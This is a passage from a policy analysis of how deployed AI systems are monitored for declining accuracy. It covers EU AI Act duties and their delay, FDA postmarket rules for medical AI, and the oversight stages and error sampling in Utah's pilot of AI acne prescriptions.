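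Neither organisation learns how the rejected applicants would have done, which was also the lender's problem. Once a year, recruiters could read 100 randomly chosen rejected applications without seeing the scores. If they usually pick out 5 applicants they would have interviewed, and one year they pick out 15, the filter has probably got worse. At five minutes per application, this takes about eight hours, and it would be a good first check for an employer that can't afford a statistician.

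### The special rule for financial institutions

Credit scoring is also on the high-risk list, so the invented lender would be the deployer of a high-risk system if it operated in the EU and bought its scorecard. A financial institution meets Article 26's monitoring duty by following the governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on it. It keeps the logs with its other regulatory records.

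A bank that builds its own credit score is also a provider. Its existing governance meets most of the Act's requirements for a quality management system, but not those for risk management, post-market monitoring or incident reporting. The bank can include the score's monitoring plan in an existing plan if that gives equivalent protection. The financial supervisor, not a separate AI authority, enforces the Act for systems directly connected with financial services.

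A bank that only uses a bought model meets the Act's monitoring duty by following its general governance rules, so it doesn't have to write two reports on the same model. But it complies even if those rules contain little about detecting decline. The Act's wording also seems to cover a hiring filter that a bank uses, although the governance rules weren't written for recruitment software.

### Whether the monitoring duties already apply

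The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Their official text, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the high-risk requirements and the duties in Article 26. These now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as lifts and toys.

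Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and sources disagree about when they apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* says they began to apply to some Annex I products on 2 August 2026. Other sources treat high-risk duties in general as postponed. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the Omnibus as delaying compliance to 2027 and 2028.

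The amended text supports Digital Policy Alert on the formal date. Article 113 makes the whole Act apply from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions that don't include Articles 72 and 73. The Omnibus also deleted the phrase "corresponding obligations" from the previous version, which had postponed those obligations for Annex I products along with the products' classification as high-risk.

But Article 111 removes almost all the practical effect. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the postponed date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Every high-risk system now on sale is in that position. The rule that defines high-risk systems doesn't apply yet either. So Articles 72 and 73 are formally in force, but on the best reading they don't yet bind the makers of these products. (Makers may have to report incidents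 under other laws, including those on medical devices.)

The exemption can last much longer than the delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that once one unit has been lawfully marketed, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. If the software company had launched its filter in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it could keep selling the same design without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer's filter has no such deadline.

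A model that nobody updates keeps its exemption, even though it is especially likely to get worse as applicants change. A major redesign to restore its accuracy could end the exemption, so the provider has a reason to delay it. Laws on data protection and discrimination still apply to these older systems.

### Standards and guidelines

A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard the EU has officially recognised) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

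The Commission's guidance is also incomplete:

| Subject | State of the guidance |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Draft in September 2025; no final version by summer 2026 |
| Which systems are high-risk | Draft in May 2026; final version due in August 2027 |
| Monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Duties of deployers under Article 26 | The Omnibus requires guidelines but sets no date |

The Commission's draft guidance on incidents explains which ones count as serious and includes a reporting form (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). In November 2026 the Commission also published a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Public bodies and lenders will need the template, but most private employers won't.

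The guidance on monitoring plans will arrive three months before the duties start for hiring software. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt, by February 2026, a compulsory template listing the elements every plan must include. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template.

### The arguments about delay and flexibility

The best argument for delay is that companies would otherwise have had to comply before anyone had told them how. A provider might build one kind of log, only for a standard to require another a year later. The Official Journal also gives late national authorities and rising costs as reasons. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million.

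The Commission first proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards. Small-business groups supported that link, while CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, wanted fixed dates. The EU chose fixed dates, which make planning easier, but if the remaining standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, and many campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for it. In the 16 months between the old and new dates, the employer in the example could filter 4,000 applications without these duties applying. Critics also disputed the Commission's view that the amendments were too technical to need a separate impact assessment. They had a point, since the Commission expected the whole package to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs.

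Some delay was reasonable given the state of the standards. It is harder to justify letting systems launched during the delay keep their exemption indefinitely. The EU could have given private users a final date, as it did for public authorities.

The argument for a flexible monitoring plan is stronger. A hiring filter and a lift fail in different ways, so a single form might make both providers fill in boxes that don't matter. But the EU could have dropped the form and still required every provider to state who supplies the true outcomes, how long they take to arrive, what result triggers an investigation and who can act on it. Without that requirement, a provider might write a long plan without saying how it will learn whether its filter works.

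### What an authority could ask to see, and the fines

Each country's market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, will enforce most of these duties. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that by summer 2026 only a few countries had told the Commission which authority would be their main point of contact. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the hiring filter built on it, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise that company instead.

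The authority can ask the provider for its technical documents, including the monitoring plan, and for the logs the provider controls. It can also examine the data the provider used to train and test the filter. It can see the source code only if it needs it to judge compliance and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. A national equality body can get relevant documents through the authority, and these could help an applicant who suspects discrimination.

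The authority could ask the employer for the name and training record of the person who oversees the filter, recent monitoring results, and evidence that this person can switch the filter off. It might learn the most by asking both organisations for the last outcome data they exchanged. If neither has any, the provider should explain how it knows that the filter is still accurate, and the employer should explain what it has been monitoring.

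Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches by providers and deployers. The maximum for misleading an authority is €7.5 million or 1 percent. Small companies face the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. If the employer's turnover is €80 million, its maximum fine for ignoring Article 26 would be €2.4 million. Countries can also issue warnings or use other measures, which would be more suitable for an employer that tried to monitor its filter but didn't know what to count.

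## Medical AI after approval

From December 2027, the EU will require makers of high-risk AI to collect performance data for as long as customers use the system. American law imposes no such general duty on makers of medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device can go on sale, relies mainly on rules written for pumps, scanners and implants. Most of these rules apply only after somebody has noticed a problem.

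They also cover only part of the AI in a hospital. A program that diagnoses or treats disease usually counts as a device, but Congress has exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can review its recommendations independently. More than 96 percent of AI devices reached the market by the "510(k)" route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

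Few of these devices have a published record of helping patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission. The search could not find studies that companies kept private, but most hospitals still have no public figure for patient benefit to use as a baseline.

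### What makers must do after launch

When a maker learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

Makers must also run a quality system, a set of written procedures for designing a device and dealing with faults. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules for these systems have followed the international standard ISO 13485. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes a trade association's list of the parts that apply after launch, which include monitoring feedback, handling complaints, and controlling products that don't meet their specification.

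A maker that wants to change a device significantly normally needs a new FDA review, unless it has a predetermined change control plan that covers the change, which the FDA agrees to in advance. For example, the plan might let the maker retrain an X-ray model every year if each new version finds at least 90 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers of AI devices don't use these plans, which the study's researchers call a "missed opportunity". The plans make it easier to repair a model that has got worse, but someone must first notice the problem.

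The FDA can also order a maker to collect data on certain devices under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This is its closest equivalent to a power to demand monitoring. But Coleman (2025) reports in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency has said this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to use it much more.

### Why falling accuracy rarely becomes an adverse event

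Suppose a hospital scans 100 patients with cancer each year, and a model marks 90 of the tumours. The hospital buys new scanners, and the model now marks only 80. A radiologist also reads every scan and finds half of the tumours the model misses. The number of patients who go home with an undetected cancer rises from 5 to 10 a year.

Months or years later, one of those ten returns with advanced disease. The hospital looks at the old scan and sees that the model missed the tumour, but the model has always missed some, and the radiologist missed this one too. Nobody can tell whether this patient is one of the five the hospital would have missed anyway. The case looks like ordinary bad luck, so the hospital probably doesn't report it as a device problem.

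The FDA's definition of a malfunction includes failing to meet performance specifications, so the drop from 90 to 80 percent might count as one if the maker had promised 90. But the drop is only visible across many patients, and an adverse event report normally describes one event. A rise in false alarms is even less likely to reach the FDA, because it mostly leads to unnecessary tests.

The American Hospital Association complains that the reporting tool has categories only for malfunction, injury and death. The association suggests adding fields for a model's stability and for differences between the training data and current patients. The new fields would help FDA analysts, but a hospital that hasn't measured either would have nothing to enter.

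In August 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, extended its voluntary reporting network to AI errors, including ones that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI had surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Over the past year, 31 percent had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small and informal to give an error rate. The bigger problem for a reporting system is that so many were unsure, since people can't report errors they don't recognise.

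### The FDA's request for comment

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA's questions covered performance metrics, data sources, how people work with the AI, and what should trigger a reassessment. The FDA said it was not announcing new expectations.

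Makers mostly told the agency to use the rules it already has. AdvaMed, a trade association, opposed new frameworks "uniquely for AI", and the endoscope maker Olympus said companies already collect device logs and complaints. They have a point, because a second set of procedures could duplicate much of the first. Device logs could also reveal a broken data feed or a change in the patients. But complaints depend on somebody noticing a fault, and complaint handling is among the problems inspectors have found most often under the new quality rules, as RAPS notes. (Those inspections cover all devices, not only AI.)

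The American Hospital Association, writing also for its affiliated doctors and nurses, wanted monitoring standards for vendors that would include performance measures, thresholds for further investigation, and a duty to keep users informed. It proposed that makers with detailed monitoring plans could, in return, get several uses of a device cleared in fewer applications. That seems a good incentive if the FDA checks whether makers carry out the plans.

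The association's proposal to exempt decision-support software from these standards is harder to defend. The association argues that clinicians review this software's recommendations independently, and that hospitals sometimes need a tool for only a few months. But a doctor reviewing one alert can't tell whether the share of correct alerts has halved since last year. Hospitals' experience with sepsis alerts is a reason to monitor software that gives advice as well as software that makes diagnoses.

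### What followed in 2026

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (Edwards, 2026, *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach but wants the FDA to refine it (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). AI is also among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Separately, the agency is working with the University of Maryland to find out what causes models to drift.

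The most practical step is the FDA's contract with ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for measuring how devices perform over time, but gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals.

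Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, calls the project a nationwide, real-time surveillance system. Yesil says ECRI will recruit an advisory group of hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data, and publish interactive dashboards. If the 12 months begin when recruitment ends, full results will not be available before spring 2028. "Real time" also seems optimistic for any device whose outcomes take months to appear.

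The contract could still help hospitals work out why a model's output has changed. If one hospital's X-ray model starts flagging twice as many patients, its staff can't easily tell whether the model, the scanner or the patients have changed. If 30 hospitals see the same jump in the week of a software update, the update is probably the cause. The hospitals that volunteer will probably be better at monitoring than most, so the results may make the devices look safer than they are in a small hospital without a data team.

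### Twelve studies that reported no oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. Yesil concludes that post-launch monitoring was "entirely absent".

That doesn't follow, because a study can leave out oversight that exists. Researchers usually write about how they built and tested a model, and may submit the paper before the hospital has settled its oversight routine. If half of all deployments have formal oversight, and one in ten of the papers about those deployments mentions it, each study has a 5 percent chance of reporting oversight. The chance that none of 12 studies does is then 0.95¹², or 54 percent, even though half of all deployments have it.

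Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random and described everything, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with formal oversight in up to about 22 percent of deployments.

Two broader reviews are more cautious. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* concludes that governance after deployment exists but is "incompletely specified" and uneven. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that the best evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries and in technically advanced fields such as radiology. The 12 studies are therefore better evidence of poor reporting than of missing oversight. Poor reporting still matters, because a hospital that wants to copy a working system has few published examples to follow.

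### The hospital's part, and who pays for it

Professional bodies have started to give hospitals a role in monitoring AI tools, which the FDA's rules mostly don't. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. It recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after launch and report safety problems confidentially. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that gathers AI results from many sites and compares them with radiologists' reports, so a hospital can see whether its results are unusual. However, if radiologists tend to follow the AI, the two will agree even when both are wrong.

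*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* gives a more detailed plan for one field. Each tool has a named clinical owner, and the hospital keeps its own record of which version is running. An oversight group decides in advance what should trigger a reassessment, such as worse calibration, more false positives, or a new scanner. Schabacker also asks who has the authority to override a device, suspend it across a unit, and bring it back into use. A ward doctor might reasonably make only the first of these decisions.

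Hospitals and makers disagree about how much of this work each should be responsible for. The American Hospital Association says vendors must answer for the integrity of what they sell, partly because hospitals can't see inside the models. It adds that many rural hospitals lack the staff for continuous measurement. But ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes the growing burden of post-market surveillance as a possible barrier to new companies.

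If experts spend five minutes on each of 250 cases and charge $150 an hour, an audit costs about $3,100. That is about $16 per hospital for a maker with 200 hospitals, and $625 per hospital for a start-up with five. An audit shared by 200 hospitals includes about one case from each, so it can detect a fault in the product but not a badly configured scanner in one hospital. It seems fair for makers to pay for the shared audit and for hospitals to pay for local checks, with public money for hospitals that can't afford them. The maker should also pay for local checks after it changes the model.

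### A broader duty in Britain

British rules are stricter for makers. Since June 2025, a company that sells devices in Great Britain has had to follow a written surveillance plan. An incident can be a deterioration in a device's performance, and makers must report certain significant increases in incidents even if each one is minor. This works much better for detecting gradual decline than a system built around single injuries, although the maker still has to measure accuracy to notice the trend.

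The health service can also use a tool for a limited time before deciding whether to adopt it fully. Draft guidance would restrict five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial period, according to Yesil. This deadline gives makers a reason to collect evidence, because they could lose the health service as a customer if they don't.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. It can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. Some of the disagreements may be differences of preference rather than errors, so the true error rate could be well below 4 percent.

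Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by doctors:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards.
- After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says the reviews in the second stage are daily.

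The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and states that Utah doesn't endorse the technology. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the AI is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot.

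Starting with full review is sensible, but 100 patients can't establish that the AI is safe. If it made errors in 2 percent of cases, there would still be a 13 percent chance that all 100 prescriptions were correct. The state would need 149 correct prescriptions in a row to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 2 percent. The second stage is more informative, since ten errors in the first 500 cases would put the true rate at roughly 1 to 4 percent and give the state a baseline for the weekly sample.

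### What a weekly sample can find

Suppose the doctor reviews 20 random cases a week and the AI makes errors in 2 percent of cases. The chance of seeing at least one error in a week is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. Over eight weeks, the doctor reviews 160 cases, and the chance rises to 96 percent.

One error doesn't show that the AI has got worse, because a stable error rate of 2 percent produces about three errors in eight weeks. The doctor needs to count errors over time and compare the total with a limit.

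| True error rate | At least one error in a week | At least one in eight weeks | Seven or more in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 96% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | more than 99% | 69% |
| 10% | 88% | more than 99% | more than 99% |

With a limit of seven, the doctor would therefore usually catch a rise to 5 percent within eight weeks, and would almost always catch a rise to 10 percent. If the doctor counted errors in separate eight-week periods, an AI that stayed at 2 percent would have about a one in four chance of causing a false alarm in a year. That is acceptable when a false alarm only means more work for doctors.

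The number of patients affected in the meantime depends on how much the service is used. At 100 prescriptions a week and a 5 percent error rate, about 40 patients would get a wrong prescription in eight weeks. At 2,000 a week, it would be 800. Utah's earlier pilot of AI prescription renewals handles this better, because doctors there check about 10 percent of cases once the early stage ends, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At 2,000 cases a week, they would check 200. Doctors in that pilot also review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, regardless of the record in other classes. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026.

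These calculations assume that the doctor recognises every error. If the doctor catches only 70 percent of them, the chance of finding one falls from 33 to 25 percent in a week and from 96 to 90 percent over eight weeks. A doctor who sees only the photograph and questionnaire that the AI used may also miss errors caused by a bad photograph or a wrong answer.

If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 20 cases a week for 40 weeks would have only a 55 percent chance of including one. Doctors should therefore also review higher-risk cases, such as patients who complain, might be pregnant, or have unclear photographs. They should keep these results separate from the random sample, or the error rate will look too high.

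### When to tighten oversight again

ASCO AI in Oncology's account gives the stages at which oversight loosens, but no result that would tighten it. The safety protocol in the agreement is the natural place for such a rule. It could have four triggers:

- After one serious error, a doctor again approves every prescription for similar patients until the company has found the cause.
- After seven errors of any kind in 160 sampled cases, daily review of every prescription resumes.
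- After a change to the model or the list of treatments, the first 100 cases need approval again.
- If the doctor misses two weekly reviews in a row, the AI stops issuing prescriptions without approval.

The limit of seven assumes that about 2 percent is an acceptable error rate. If the second stage showed a rate of 0.5 percent, the limit should be lower. The state should also set the limit before the third stage begins, because a company that has already seen its results will be tempted to choose a limit it can meet.

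Someone outside the company should check some of the same cases. One of the doctors who oversee the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, and may be reluctant to record the seventh error. The agreement already allows the company to share data with the state and with state-vetted outside auditors. An auditor could reread 20 old cases a month without seeing the first doctor's verdict, and the state could tighten oversight if the two often disagreed.
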